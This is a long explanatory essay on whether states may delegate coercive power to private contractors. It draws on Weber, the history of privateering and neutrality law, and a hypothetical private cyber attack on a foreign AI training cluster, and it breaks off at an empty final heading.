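# Inherently governmental functions and the limits on delegating coercive power to private contractors

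## What does it mean to say that some uses of force belong to the state alone?

An inherently governmental function is a task that a government must carry out through its own officials rather than a private company. The term comes from United States contracting law, which reserves for federal employees the work most closely tied to the public interest. The underlying idea is older and is not limited to the United States. Many legal systems and political theories hold that certain uses of force belong to the state, and that a firm does not gain the right to kill, imprison or destroy merely because someone in government pays it to.

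States buy nearly everything from companies, including weapons, which makes it seem odd to say that some uses of force belong to the state alone. The world's 100 largest arms producers earned a record $766 billion from arms and military services in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's release *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026). Hardly anyone thinks a government must build its own missiles, but a government that paid the manufacturer to choose the targets would face an outcry and, in many places, a lawsuit.

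A Cato Institute commentary on military contractors traces the debate to an expectation, built up over time, that certain functions belong to the government alone. Even people who want very little government tend to share this expectation. *Inherent or Non-Inherent*, a HuffPost opinion piece, quotes the economist Milton Friedman, whose short list of basic state functions began with defending the nation and preventing some people from coercing others. The list alone doesn't settle whether the state must carry out these functions itself. A city can be responsible for its roads and still hire a firm to pave them, so anyone who thinks force is different needs to explain why.

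### Supplying the tool, carrying out the order, choosing the target

Coercive power is the power to kill, detain, seize, destroy or disable against the will of those affected. States coerce by threatening force as well as by using it, as the philosopher Ralf Bader observes in *De facto monopolies and the justification of the state*. One difference between contracting for force and contracting for asphalt is that force is directed at people who never agreed to the contract between the agency and the company.

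Delegation means giving another party the authority to act. A government that buys a rifle, or advice on where to aim it, has not delegated that authority as long as its own people make the decision and fire the weapon. The same distinction applies to American military hacking. Contractors supply the armed forces with exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws. But according to *Contractors at the Keyboard*, a June 2026 event notice from the Institute for Security and Technology, the "hands-on-keyboard" work of breaking in belonged to uniformed personnel, even when they used a contractor's exploit.

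That line was already being challenged. In the same month, Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had put a pilot program for contractor cyber operations into its annual defense policy bill. A company in such a program could go from supplying operations to carrying out the break-ins itself, while an officer still chose the target.

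The decision to use force is what people most want to reserve for the state, but it is surprisingly hard to tell who makes it. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of August 12, lets vetted American companies hack foreign criminal groups under federal supervision, which one expert called a "pretty big shift in U.S. cyber policy" (CyberScoop, 2026). Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. The government therefore formally decides, but the companies propose the operations, using threat information from private firms and public agencies. An official who signs a finished target package does decide something, but how much depends on whether that official had the time and knowledge to refuse.

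In *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns*, the political scientist Janice Thomson (1994) distinguished the authority to decide on violence from ownership of the means to carry it out. A state with a modern standing army has both, as do pirates, who act for themselves. A privateer is a privately owned ship that a state has licensed to capture enemy vessels for a share of the proceeds, so the state authorizes the violence but a private party owns the ship. Thomson also treated payment as a separate matter. Before the nineteenth century, poor states leased whole armies to rich ones, so a market in force does not require private companies.

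Her scheme is useful, but privateers fit it less neatly than it suggests. The state decided who the enemy was, but the captain decided which ships to chase. Much of the later disagreement about contractors is over which of these choices counts as the decision to use force, and a government can keep the first while losing most of its control over the second.

### What Weber's monopoly rules out

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as a human community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory". This definition is poorly suited to serve as a rule against contractors, although writers on private force often quote it as one.

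In "Politics as a Vocation," Weber argued that the state cannot be defined by its tasks, because political associations have taken on almost every task at some time and no task has always been theirs alone. He defined the state instead by its characteristic means, which is force. The lecture therefore offers no list of jobs that only officials may do, and if Weber is right, no such list could define the state.

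Weber used "legitimate" descriptively, to mean "considered to be legitimate". A state has its monopoly when people by and large accept it as the source of the right to use violence, whether or not they ought to, so even a thoroughly unjust state could have one. Thomson asked whose opinion counts. She pointed out that most of the people whom early state-builders subdued did not regard the violence as legitimate and resisted it for centuries. If other states are the judges, the state easily meets the definition, because governments as a group do not accept rebels or separatists as legitimate users of force.

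Weber also said that other institutions and individuals have a right to use force "only to the extent to which the state permits it". The Cato Institute commentary is right that people remember this part less well, but it means that the state monopolizes the right to *authorize* force. A store guard who detains a thief under a statute does not break that monopoly, and neither does a privateer with a valid commission.

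Weber's definition allows a state to permit others to use force, so a common objection from history is weaker than it appears. Thaler (2021), in *Delegation, Sponsorship, and Autonomy*, uses the long history of delegated coercion to oppose the view that a monopoly on legitimate violence is the foundation of modern states. Thaler is right that states delegated coercion to pirates and mercantile companies in earlier centuries and delegate it to militias and private military companies now, but Weber's definition covers delegation that the state permits.

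Cases are harder when the state cannot take the permission back. Thaler does not assume that a state can control the group it has empowered, and gives the example of Renamo, a Mozambican rebel group. Rhodesia's intelligence agency formed Renamo, which over time won its own domestic following. Such cases bear on Weber's requirement that a state "successfully" claim a monopoly on legitimate force.

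Critics of contractors can still draw an argument from Weber's history in the lecture, though not from his definition. The feudal vassal supplied his own equipment and provisions for war, and his lord's power rested on a bond of personal loyalty. Princes built the modern state by taking the means of war and administration from such private holders, until officials no longer personally owned the weapons or money they controlled. A company that supplies its own hackers, code and servers is more like a vassal than an official. Whether that makes the government dangerously dependent is a factual question whose answer depends on the contract and on how easily the government could do the work itself.

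Weber's definition also covers only force "within a given territory", so it leaves out a company that attacks a computer in another country. Thomson complained that theorists who followed Weber had generally failed to distinguish violence at home from violence abroad. She treated the state's claim to control force that leaves its territory as a separate achievement, with its own causes.

### Four claims that people run together

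The claim that a company may not use certain kinds of force for the state can mean at least four things, and an argument for one often does not support the others.

The claim that some uses of force belong to the state alone may be about procurement, meaning that government contracting rules forbid agencies to hire contractors for this work. In the United States, those rules depend on the term "inherently governmental function", which the Congressional Research Service (2014), the research arm of Congress, found defined in several overlapping ways. Such rules bind the hiring agency but largely do not cover a company acting without a contract. A legislature can also amend any that are set by statute.

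An ordinary statute cannot cure a constitutional defect in delegating force. Constitutional claims raise two separate questions, whether the government may delegate the power at all and whether the limits on government still apply once a private party holds it. In *Reining in Private Agents*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni observes that the US Constitution and much of statutory law protect individuals against intrusion by the government, and he presents evidence from three major areas in which private agents get around those restraints on a very large scale. If he is right, a state could act more freely by delegating power to private parties.

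International law may also prohibit an act no matter who performs it. In other cases, it lets a state hire a company but can require that state to make reparation to another state for what the company does. This obligation depends on attribution, the legal step that treats the conduct of a person or company as the conduct of a state. A soldier's official acts are attributed to the state automatically, while a company's acts are attributed to it only if further conditions are met.

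Finally, someone may think it morally wrong to delegate force to contractors even where every law permits it, as some critics of private prisons do. The legal scholar Mary Sigler, whom Volokh quotes in a law review article, argues that a liberal state punishes in the name of the people. On her view, delegating punishment is troubling for reasons other than poor food or high costs, so the objection applies even to well-run private prisons.

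One way to distinguish the claims is to imagine a government employee doing the same thing. Suppose an army engineer, rather than a contractor, blows up a bridge in a foreign country. The procurement objection no longer applies. There may still be a constitutional question, but it is now about who can order an attack. The international objection to destroying another country's bridge is almost unchanged, and the act is easier to attribute to the attacking state. If the moral objection is just as strong, it was mainly about the explosion, not the use of a contractor.

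### A company and a foreign training cluster

The same questions arise in a still-hypothetical case. An American company has the skill to disable an AI project in another country. The project depends on a training cluster, a large installation of specialized chips on which developers train an AI model, together with the power and cooling equipment that keeps the chips running. The company would break into the cluster's computers remotely and wreck enough equipment to halt the work, and its planners expect nobody to die.

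This would be a cyber effects operation, which the White House memorandum defines as activity through computer networks that manipulates, disrupts, denies, degrades or destroys information systems, the data on them or the infrastructure they control. The company's relation to its own government can vary even when the technical act is the same, and there are four arrangements to distinguish.

In the *unauthorized* arrangement, the company chooses the target, supplies the tools and carries out the attack without a request or approval from anyone in government. It may believe that the foreign project endangers everyone, or it may want to get rid of a competitor.

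In the *deniable* arrangement, officials want the cluster disabled and secretly encourage the company to do it, but sign nothing. If the operation comes to light, they can say that a private firm acted on its own. Governments have used armed groups in this way with far more bloodshed. Thaler cites Sudan, where the government set up, armed and directed the Janjaweed militias and denied responsibility for the atrocities they committed in Darfur.

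In the *contracted* arrangement, an agency hires the company and approves each operation before it begins. The August memorandum describes a real program that is similar, in which companies must sign a contract with the Justice Department or Homeland Security. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks the terms. A company that finds it has gone outside an approved operation, for example by entering a computer inside the United States, must stop and report it.

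The parallel is incomplete, because the program covers only foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against the United States, its people or its interests. It excludes any group that is an institutional part of a foreign government or operates wholly under a foreign government's direction. A foreign AI laboratory would not ordinarily qualify as a target. The program's two directors also may not approve an operation that is likely to cause death or serious injury, or that would amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. The company in the hypothetical case would therefore need a contract under some other authority.

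In the *commissioned* arrangement, the company holds a letter of marque that Congress has authorized by statute. Such state commissions once made privateers lawful, and some now advocate them as licenses for private hackers. The letter states openly whom the company may attack and on what terms. Within those terms, the company chooses when and how to attack without asking an official to approve each operation.

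## How did states end privateering and claim violence abroad for themselves?

For centuries, governments licensed private ships to attack foreign ones. By the early twentieth century, nearly every naval power had renounced the practice. Their reasons matter for deciding how far governments may delegate coercive power to contractors, because we have different grounds for keeping a limit adopted on principle than one accepted as part of a bargain.

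### From private grievance to public war

Letters of marque date from the Middle Ages, when a merchant wronged by foreigners could ask his monarch for permission to recover the loss by force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 1)* (2025). Originally, a letter of marque let the holder cross the border, and a separate letter of reprisal let him seize property, often from other subjects of the wrongdoer's ruler. Claimants usually wanted both, and the two documents merged into one.

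A reprisal of this kind did not require a war, and it had a natural limit because the holder was in effect collecting a debt. As governments began using commissions for their own military ends, shipowners no longer needed a grievance. A wartime privateer could keep capturing enemy ships until the war ended or the government revoked his commission.

The older motive of recovering private losses survived. According to *The Most Successful American Privateer* (Munro, 1913), James DeWolf, a merchant in Bristol, Rhode Island, had lost heavily to British warships before the War of 1812 and had kept an accurate account of his losses. Within two weeks of the declaration of war, he wrote to the Secretary of War for a commission for the *Yankee*, an armed brig he had just bought. The government no longer needed to ask for such an account, which a medieval king would have wanted to see before authorizing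 reprisals.

### How the license worked

The U.S. Congress gave the president power to commission privateers on June 18, 1812, in the same act that declared war on Britain. Eight days later, Congress set out the terms in *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods*.

An applicant first filed a signed statement giving the ship's name, tonnage and armament, the owners' names and addresses, and the size of the crew. The owners and the commander then gave a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 if the ship carried more than 150 men, guaranteed by at least two people with no stake in the ship. They had to pay this sum if anyone aboard broke American law, a treaty or the president's instructions, or if the owners failed to compensate for any unlawful damage. The bond was substantial compared with the cost of fitting out a typical privateer, which Tabarrok and Nowrasteh (2015) put at about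 $25,000 in *Privateers!* A court could also sell the ship to pay a judgment.

The commission covered only the ships and goods of the British government and its subjects. The president could issue instructions that narrowed the targets further, and in *The Thomas Gibbons, Rockwell, Master* (1814) the Supreme Court held unanimously that the act gave him full authority to issue one such instruction. He could also revoke any commission at will. The commander had to keep a daily journal, surrender it to customs officers on his return and show it to any American warship he met. Sailors who committed crimes aboard his ship faced trial on the same terms as sailors in the navy.

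Captors owned a captured ship only once a court had ruled in their favor. Before unloading anything, they had to bring the ship into an American or friendly port and put their case to a court, which in the United States was a federal district court. The judge examined the ship's papers and questioned the people captured with it. If the ship was lawful prize, the court "condemned" it, which transferred ownership to the captors, and a further act of January 1813 gave the federal marshal sixty days to sell it at public auction. If the captors had acted without just cause, the judge could order them to return the ship. If they had lacked even probable cause, he could also award damages, for which the owners, the commander and the privateering ship itself were liable. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh report that a court threw out the first two American captures of the war because the British captains had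 had no chance to learn that it had begun.

The government took its share in customs duties, which together with other taxes and auctioneers' fees typically absorbed half the value of a prize. Two percent of the net prize money went to a fund for the wounded and for the widows and orphans of the dead. Owners and crew divided the rest by written agreement or, if they had none, half and half.

Privateers were supervised much more than the word "privateer" suggests, but most of the supervision came after a capture because the captain chose his own targets. A prize court could return a ship and award money for an unlawful attack, which was a workable remedy for stolen cargo but a poor one for the death of a crew.

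### The *Yankee*'s fifth cruise

DeWolf got his commission on July 13, 1812. Under the *Yankee*'s articles of agreement, he and his partner supplied the ship, guns and stores, decided where it would cruise, and took half the net proceeds. The crew divided the other half into shares: sixteen for the captain, nine for the first lieutenant and one for each boy. A man who lost an arm or a leg would receive $300, and the first to board an enemy ship would receive an extra half share.

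The privateer's first cruise paid more than $700 a share, and the fourth paid $17.29. At the start of the fifth, Munro writes, some sailors swam ashore before the ship had left Bristol harbor. A British warship later chased her into New Bedford, where almost the whole crew deserted. She had taken four prizes, and three were worthless. The fourth, a full-rigged ship called the *San Jose Indiano*, reached Portland, Maine, and sold with her cargo for more than half a million dollars. The owners received $223,313.10, Captain Elisha Snow received $15,789.69, or about $987 a share, and one of the cabin boys received $738.19.

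Over six cruises, the *Yankee* captured British property worth more than $5 million and sent about $1 million back to Bristol. Much of the difference was in prizes that never reached a friendly port. The owners' instructions for the third cruise assumed that the British would retake half of its prizes. A recaptured ship was worth nothing to the owners, though its capture was still a nuisance to the enemy and so useful to a government that wanted to hurt British trade. Munro stresses that the *Yankee* was an exception, since most privateers barely covered their expenses and many lost money.

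### What governments got for their licenses

The United States commissioned roughly 500 privateers during the War of 1812. They took 1,344 prizes, according to Sea History (1991), or fewer than three each on average. They also entered the war quickly. The *Comet* of Baltimore received her commission eleven days after the declaration of war and took her first prize within another month. The navy had eight seaworthy ships at the time. The government paid nothing to build, arm or man the privateers.

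Privateers wanted captures they could sell, which was only loosely related to winning the war. They generally ran from warships. They also liked to ransom a captured ship back to its captain for a promise of payment, which saved them the trouble of sailing it home. The ransomed ship then went on carrying British cargo. The *Comet*'s captain ransomed ships this way at least four times, for $5,000 each. For similar reasons, privateers released prisoners, who could then return to sea for the enemy.

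Congress tried to fix this by outlawing ransom in 1813, raising the bounty for a prisoner from $20 to $100 over two years, and offering half the value of any armed British vessel that a privateer burned or sank. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh, who favor reviving parts of the system, concede that these changes made privateers increasingly like government contractors. A government gains less from paying people in plunder when it has less interest in plunder for its own sake.

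Privateers were harder to control once peace came. Benjamin Franklin had warned in 1782 that privateersmen would turn to robbery when their wars ended, and events after 1815 proved him right. The naval historian Michael Crawford describes a surge of privateering and piracy during the Latin American wars of independence. American citizens illegally joined in, attacking merchant ships of countries at peace with the United States. Pirates in the Gulf of Mexico and along the Florida coast took hundreds of American ships, according to HistoryNet, which blames the country's own wartime reliance on privateers. The bonds and prize courts of 1812 had worked because a captain needed an American court to turn his capture into money. They gave the government little control over crews that sailed under another country's commission or without one.

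Chartered trading companies held a much broader license than privateers. A privateer's commission covered one ship and one war, whereas a charter could give a company the trade of a whole region and the right to keep soldiers, build forts and fight there. The English East India Company conquered much of India with its own army, and the British government took over its rule only in 1858, after a large rebellion. Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), a review of Janice Thomson's book, lists such "quasi-independent merchant companies" among the violent actors that states accepted as a normal part of international life. No prize court reviewed the companies' conquests, so the companies were even harder to supervise than privateers.

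### The Declaration of Paris

Britain and France chose not to commission privateers in the Crimean War, which they fought against Russia from 1854. In 1856, delegates at the peace congress in Paris made that choice permanent. The first article of their *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* reads, "Privateering is, and remains, abolished". The other three articles protected enemy goods on neutral ships and neutral goods on enemy ships, except for contraband, and made a blockade binding only if a real force kept ships out.

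Britain, France, Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire signed the declaration, and by Crawford's count 45 more states joined later. A state had to accept all four articles or none. The declaration bound its members only in their dealings with one another.

The United States refused to join, although it had wanted similar protections for neutral trade for decades. President Franklin Pierce had given the main reason in 1854. The country had many merchant ships and few warships. If both sides in a war gave up privateers, a large enemy navy could still seize American merchant ships, while the United States would lose its chief means of hitting back. Secretary of State William Marcy therefore offered to accept the ban if navies also stopped seizing private property at sea. He added that Americans considered large permanent navies "dangerous to civil liberty" and would not accept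 a rule that forced them to build one. Several European governments liked Marcy's amendment, but Britain resisted it, and the next president, James Buchanan, suspended the talks in 1857.

The United States changed its position in 1861, when it had a stronger navy than its opponent. The Confederacy had announced that it would commission privateers against Northern shipping, and Secretary of State William Seward offered to join the declaration without Marcy's amendment. He hoped that its members would then treat the ban as covering the Southern states. Britain agreed to let the United States join, but only on the condition that this would have no bearing on the American conflict. Britain held that the Confederacy had never joined and was free to use privateers, and Seward withdrew the offer.

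When the United States went to war with Spain in 1898, neither country had joined the Declaration of Paris. Scott Wagner, writing on privateering in that war, notes that the second-largest headline on the front page of the *New York Times* for April 25 was "Spain to Use Privateers". President William McKinley's government announced that it would not use privateers and would follow the declaration's rules anyway. That December, McKinley asked Congress to support a new attempt to reach an agreement protecting private property at sea. The United States had thus stopped using privateers but kept the right to use them as something to trade for that protection.

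### Control, diplomacy or navies?

Thomson argues that states gave up private violence because the trouble it caused came to outweigh the benefit. In this account, rulers at first gained from force that they did not pay for and could deny when convenient. Over time, they found that they could neither control the people they had licensed nor convincingly disown them, and private captains drew them into quarrels with other states.

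The piracy after 1815 supports the explanation that states abolished privateering because they had lost control of it, but the date of the ban does not. If loss of control had driven abolition, the ban would probably have come in the 1820s, when the disorder was at its worst. In 1823 John Quincy Adams, then secretary of state, proposed that Britain, France and Russia agree to end both privateering and naval seizure of merchant ships. He expected Britain to be receptive because of its losses to Latin American privateers. The talks with Britain failed, mostly for unrelated reasons, and British opposition continued after Adams became president. When the idea of a ban came up again in 1853, most countries had largely forgotten privateering as a weapon.

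That last observation comes from the historian Jan Lemnitzer, whose book Hattendorf (2015) reviews in *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering*. Lemnitzer argues that the ban was aimed only at the United States. Britain and the United States had the world's two largest merchant fleets and might well have gone to war. American merchant ships were the main threat to British trade because their owners could easily convert them into privateers. Lemnitzer's earlier article, *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013), describes how Britain accepted broader rights for neutrals in return for the abolition of privateering. It also explains that the treaty bound only its members but could still hurt a country that stayed out, because it closed most of the world's ports to privateers, which needed somewhere to leave their prizes when far from home.

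Some people in Britain doubted that this was a good bargain. In an 1875 parliamentary debate preserved in U.S. State Department records, a speaker recalled that in 1866 and 1867 the House had leaned toward withdrawing from the declaration. This is a reason to doubt how much Britain gained, but not to doubt that its diplomats had expected to gain.

Tabarrok and Nowrasteh put more weight on taxes and technology. Governments had relied on privateers because they could not afford large navies in peacetime. Once they could collect enough tax to keep a permanent fleet, privateers competed with it for experienced sailors, and as warships grew more specialized, converted merchant ships became less useful in a fight. This account predicts fairly well that a trading country with a small navy would object to a ban. It explains less well why anyone wanted a treaty. A state that no longer needs privateers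 can stop commissioning them. It has reason to negotiate a ban only if another state might still use them, and in 1856 that state was the United States.

So I find Lemnitzer's explanation of the ban the most convincing, while the growth of navies explains why so many governments could agree to it without giving up much. The problem of control that Thomson describes helped give privateering its bad name but was not enough to end it.

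Moral objections to privateering were common and sincere. Quakers would not even buy captured goods, and American peace societies petitioned Congress in 1819 and 1820 against privateering, which they saw as bloodshed for private gain. Governments, however, tended to uphold the principle only while it required little sacrifice. The United States and Prussia had promised in a 1785 treaty not to commission privateers against each other. When the treaty came up for renewal in 1797, Secretary of State Timothy Pickering told his negotiator to drop the promise, because privateers were the country's chief means of harming an enemy at sea.

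Marcy also pointed out that if the objection to privateers was that they fought out of greed, it applied equally to naval crews, who received a share of what they captured. The Paris declaration did not abolish naval prize money or stop navies from seizing enemy merchant ships. A merchant who lost everything to a warship was no better off than one who lost it to the *Yankee*. The governments that agreed to abolish privateering therefore acted mainly out of interest, and they changed who could seize property at sea far more than what could be seized.

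The ban on privateering nevertheless outlasted the bargain behind it. In 1907 a peace conference at The Hague required any merchant ship converted for war to be under a state's direct authority and immediate control, with a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline. The United States again declined to sign, because the conference would not protect private property at sea. It abandoned that cause on December 7, 1941, when it ordered its submarines to attack all Japanese shipping. Twenty years later it ratified a United Nations convention that defined a warship much as the Hague rule had. According to Crawford, nobody at the time remarked that the country had just renounced privateering.

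## Why do states forbid their citizens to launch private wars?

The Declaration of Paris stopped governments from licensing private ships, but it did not cover people who attacked a foreign country on their own account or under someone else's commission. States dealt with them through the law of neutrality. A neutral state stays out of other countries' wars, and in return the warring states must respect its territory and most of its trade. It cannot fairly claim that protection while one side arms ships in its harbors, so it has to restrain its own population as well as its navy. Doing so is also in its own interest, because a country attacked from across a border may retaliate against everyone on the other side, and a few hundred adventurers can thus start a war that no legislature voted for.

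### Genet's privateers

The United States faced this danger in 1793, when it had no navy. France had just gone to war with Britain, and its new envoy, Edmond-Charles Genet, landed at Charleston, South Carolina, in April. He began commissioning privateers with largely American crews before presenting himself to President George Washington, and went on to plan attacks on Spanish Florida and Louisiana. Washington proclaimed that the country would stay out of the war and would prosecute citizens who joined in.

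Gideon Henfield, a sailor from Salem, Massachusetts, signed on to one of these ships, the *Citizen Genet*, and brought a captured British vessel into Philadelphia. Prosecutors had no statute to charge him under, so they argued that he had broken the law of nations and his country's treaties, which were part of American law. Justice James Wilson told the jury they were right, but the jury acquitted Henfield. Many Americans favored France, and many disliked punishing a man for something no legislature had made a crime.

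In the Neutrality Act of June 5, 1794, Congress made it a crime on American soil to accept a foreign commission, arm a ship for a foreign war, or launch a military expedition against a country at peace with the United States.

### What counts as an expedition

The ban on expeditions survives as section 960 of the federal criminal code. The U.S. Code's *Expedition against friendly nation* (2019) makes it a crime to knowingly begin, prepare, finance or join a "military or naval expedition or enterprise" while inside the United States. The expedition must be one "to be carried on from thence" against the territory of a foreign state, colony, district or people with whom the United States is at peace. The maximum sentence is three years, as it was in 1794.

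A person can commit a "neutrality" offense even when no other countries are at war with each other. John L. O'Sullivan, the journalist usually credited with the phrase "manifest destiny", was indicted in the 1850s over an expedition against Cuba, and the court refused to quash the indictment. According to the report in Federal Cases, judges and the executive had always applied the law to attacks on a friendly power "at peace with all the world".

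Most of the case law on what counts as an expedition comes from the 1890s, when Cuban exiles were sending men and guns from American ports to a rebellion against Spain. In *United States v. Pena et al*, a federal court in Delaware held in 1895 that the section did not prohibit shipping arms abroad or leaving the country, alone or in an unarmed group, to join a foreign war. An expedition required "a military organization of some kind". Selling rifles and traveling to the war were therefore each legal, but people who combined them risked prison.

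The Supreme Court considered such a combination in *Wiborg v. United States* (1896). According to U.S. Reports, prosecutors charged the captain and two mates of the steamer *Horsa* with preparing an expedition against Cuba at the port of Philadelphia. The ship had left with an ordinary cargo, then picked up a few dozen men and boxes of weapons off the New Jersey coast and let them off near Cuba in small boats. The Court upheld the captain's conviction but reversed those of the mates because there was too little evidence that they had known the plan when they sailed. It approved the trial judge's instruction that the men did not need uniforms or drill. It was enough that they had combined and organized in the United States to go and make war on a foreign government, and had equipped themselves to do it.

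Lower courts agreed. Under *United States v. O'Brien*, everyone who planned such an expedition or knowingly helped transport it was guilty, including a shipowner who supplied the vessel. But the judge in *United States v. Hughes* told jurors that no recognized authority had precisely defined an expedition, and left them to decide whether the men in question were one or just passengers.

No reported decision has applied section 960 to a purely digital attack, such as the one on the foreign training cluster. Parts of the text fit well, since the cluster stands on foreign territory and the attack would be "carried on from" the United States more literally than a landing in Cuba was. Congress also wrote "enterprise" as an alternative to "expedition", and the *Wiborg* court treated it as the somewhat broader word. The word "military" is harder to satisfy, because the courts in all of these cases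 assumed a body of people who travel somewhere with weapons. Courts also tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. A dozen salaried engineers who wreck a cooling system from an office do act together for a hostile purpose, but a judge might well decide that the statute does not cover them unless Congress says so explicitly.

Prosecutors would have easier options. The main American anti-hacking statute covers breaking into the computers. Section 956 of the criminal code, a neighboring provision, carries up to 25 years in prison for conspiring in the United States to destroy specific property of a foreign government with which the country is at peace, or certain public facilities abroad, such as utilities. Section 956 does not require an expedition, and it would plainly protect a cluster owned by a foreign government, but perhaps not one owned by a private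 laboratory.

### The filibusters

The law faced its hardest test in the 1850s from filibusters, private adventurers who raised armies in the United States to seize land in Latin America. Narciso López, a Venezuelan-born former Spanish general, wanted to take Cuba from Spain, and many of his backers hoped to bring it into the Union as a slave state. In May 1850 he landed at Cárdenas with more than 500 men, held the town for a few hours and fled to Florida. Federal prosecutors indicted López and several prominent supporters, including the governor of Mississippi. They tried one of the supporters, former senator John Henderson, three times in New Orleans, but each jury deadlocked, and the government dropped the remaining cases. López sailed again in August 1851. The Spanish captured him and executed him in Havana, along with about 50 of his American followers.

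William Walker, a Tennessean, got further. He invaded Mexico in 1853, failed, and stood trial in San Francisco, where a jury acquitted him in eight minutes. In 1855 one side in Nicaragua's civil war invited him in under a contract that described his men as colonists, which made it harder to prove that they were a military expedition. Walker took the city of Granada within months, made himself president in 1856 and revoked the country's ban on slavery. The armies of the neighboring republics drove him out in 1857. He raised another force that autumn, and Commodore Hiram Paulding of the U.S. Navy landed in Nicaragua and arrested him.

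President James Buchanan released Walker and told Congress that Paulding had committed "a grave error" by making the arrest on foreign soil. A New Orleans jury then failed to agree on a verdict, and the government gave up the prosecution. During Walker's last expedition, in 1860, a British naval captain handed him over to Honduras, where a firing squad shot him.

Local opinion explains much of the jurors' behavior. Prosecutors had to try these men in the ports they had sailed from, where newspapers treated them as heroes and investors had bought their bonds. Presidents had mixed motives. James Polk had tried to buy Cuba in 1848, and Franklin Pierce recognized Walker's government in 1856, partly because Nicaragua controlled a route between the Atlantic and the Pacific. Both wanted some of what the filibusters were after, but not a war with Spain or Britain to get it. The law could still stop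 an expedition if the president wanted to enforce it. In 1849, President Zachary Taylor used the navy to break up López's first expedition before it could sail. Stopping ships worked better than trying people afterward.

### The *Alabama*

A few years later, the United States was the country complaining. In 1862, the Laird shipyard near Liverpool built a fast cruiser for the Confederacy. Britain banned equipping warships against a friendly state, so Confederate agents arranged to fit the guns elsewhere. The American minister in London sent the British government evidence of the ship's purpose. The papers sat for several days with a law officer who had fallen ill, and the ship sailed on the day his colleagues advised seizing her. She took on her guns in the Azores, became the *Alabama*, and captured or burned more than 60 merchant ships in under two years. The Confederacy commissioned her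 as a warship, so the private party in this case was the shipbuilder, and the ship was not a privateer.

In an 1871 treaty, Britain and the United States sent the dispute to five arbitrators in Geneva. The treaty required a neutral government to use "due diligence" to stop anyone in its territory from fitting out a ship that the government had reasonable ground to believe would make war on a friendly power. Britain accepted this rule for the arbitration but denied that it had been law in 1862.

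The tribunal ruled in September 1872 that a neutral must take care in proportion to the danger its failure would create for the warring states, and that Britain could not excuse itself by pointing to gaps in its own statutes. The arbitrators awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama*, the *Florida* and, for part of her cruise, the *Shenandoah*. They did not hold Britain liable for every Confederate raider with some British connection, so due diligence required the government to act with proper care, not to prevent all harm. They also refused to consider the cost to the United States of fighting a longer war.

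The award made Britain pay for failing to act, and a broader duty to prevent harm from one's territory later developed alongside it. But Britain had agreed to arbitrate with the United States, which could have armed raiders against British trade in a future war. Nicaragua had no such leverage, and the United States made no comparable payment for Walker.

### Modern coup plots

In March 2004, Zimbabwean police arrested Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, and more than 60 other men in Harare, where they had stopped to collect weapons. The men were on their way to overthrow the president of Equatorial Guinea, a small, oil-rich African state. Mann spent four years in prison in Zimbabwe and more than a year in Equatorial Guinea, which then pardoned him. South Africa, where much of the recruiting took place, had a 1998 law against unlicensed foreign military assistance. Mark Thatcher,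 the son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty to breaking that law by helping to pay for a helicopter. He received a fine of three million rand and a suspended sentence.

American prosecutors were more cautious after a raid on Venezuela in May 2020. Jordan Goudreau, a former American special forces soldier, ran a Florida company called Silvercorp USA, which had negotiated a contract with advisers to the opposition leader Juan Guaidó. Guaidó's side said it had dropped the deal, but about 60 men, most of them Venezuelan deserters, set out by boat from Colombia anyway. Venezuelan forces killed several and captured most of the rest. The Justice Department indicted Goudreau in 2024 for smuggling weapons, but not for launching an expedition under section 960. That charge would have invited the argument that the men were fighting for the man Washington recognized as Venezuela's president.

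Prosecutors did use section 960 after the murder of Haiti's president, Jovenel Moïse. On July 7, 2021, former Colombian soldiers stormed his house, shot him dead in his bedroom and badly wounded his wife. The planning and much of the money came from South Florida. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Defendants Convicted in Plot to Kill Haitian President Jovenel Moïse*, Arcangel Pretel Ortiz directed the tactical side, his business partner Antonio Intriago handled payroll and equipment, Walter Veintemilla arranged a $175,000 loan, and James Solages worked with allies in Haiti and went along on the attack. The operation cost little by military standards. Canada-haiti.ca's *The Miami Trial for the Assassination of Haitian President Jovenel Moïse* reports that prosecutors traced about $343,000 in funding, a figure it describes as low.

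The plotters expected the government they installed to pay them. Their first candidate to lead it was Christian Emmanuel Sanon, a Florida pastor. *Florida pastor convicted of US charges related to assassination of Haitian President* (Fischer, 2026) describes an understanding that Sanon would give two Florida security companies contracts for infrastructure, security forces and military equipment. Sanon also falsely claimed to have the State Department's support, according to Newsroom America's *Federal Jury in Miami Convicts Fifth Defendant in Assassination of Haitian President* (2026), and Pretel Ortiz wore imitation American military uniforms. A recruit could not easily have distinguished this unauthorized operation from one the US government had secretly approved.

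On May 8, 2026, a Miami jury convicted Pretel Ortiz, Intriago, Veintemilla and Solages of "expedition against a friendly nation", conspiring to kill and kidnap a person abroad, and providing material support for the killing, among other charges. A second jury convicted Sanon on all eight counts on November 18. All five face up to life in prison on the killing and support charges, whereas the expedition charge, under section 960, does not carry a life sentence. Sanon's sentencing is due in February 2027, and his lawyer has said she will appeal. Fischer reports that by November prosecutors had charged more than 40 people over the assassination, and five were serving life sentences. About 30 of the accused were charged in a single September indictment (ABC News, *30 indicted for role in assassination of Haitian President Jovenel Moise*, 2026).

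These verdicts extend the old idea of an expedition. The men in Haiti were a recognizable squad of soldiers, but they were Colombians who never assembled in Florida, and their allies bought the guns on Haiti's black market. The plan, the money and some body armor came from Florida. If the convictions survive appeal, it will be harder to argue that section 960 requires armed men to leave an American port.

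### Are officials bound too?

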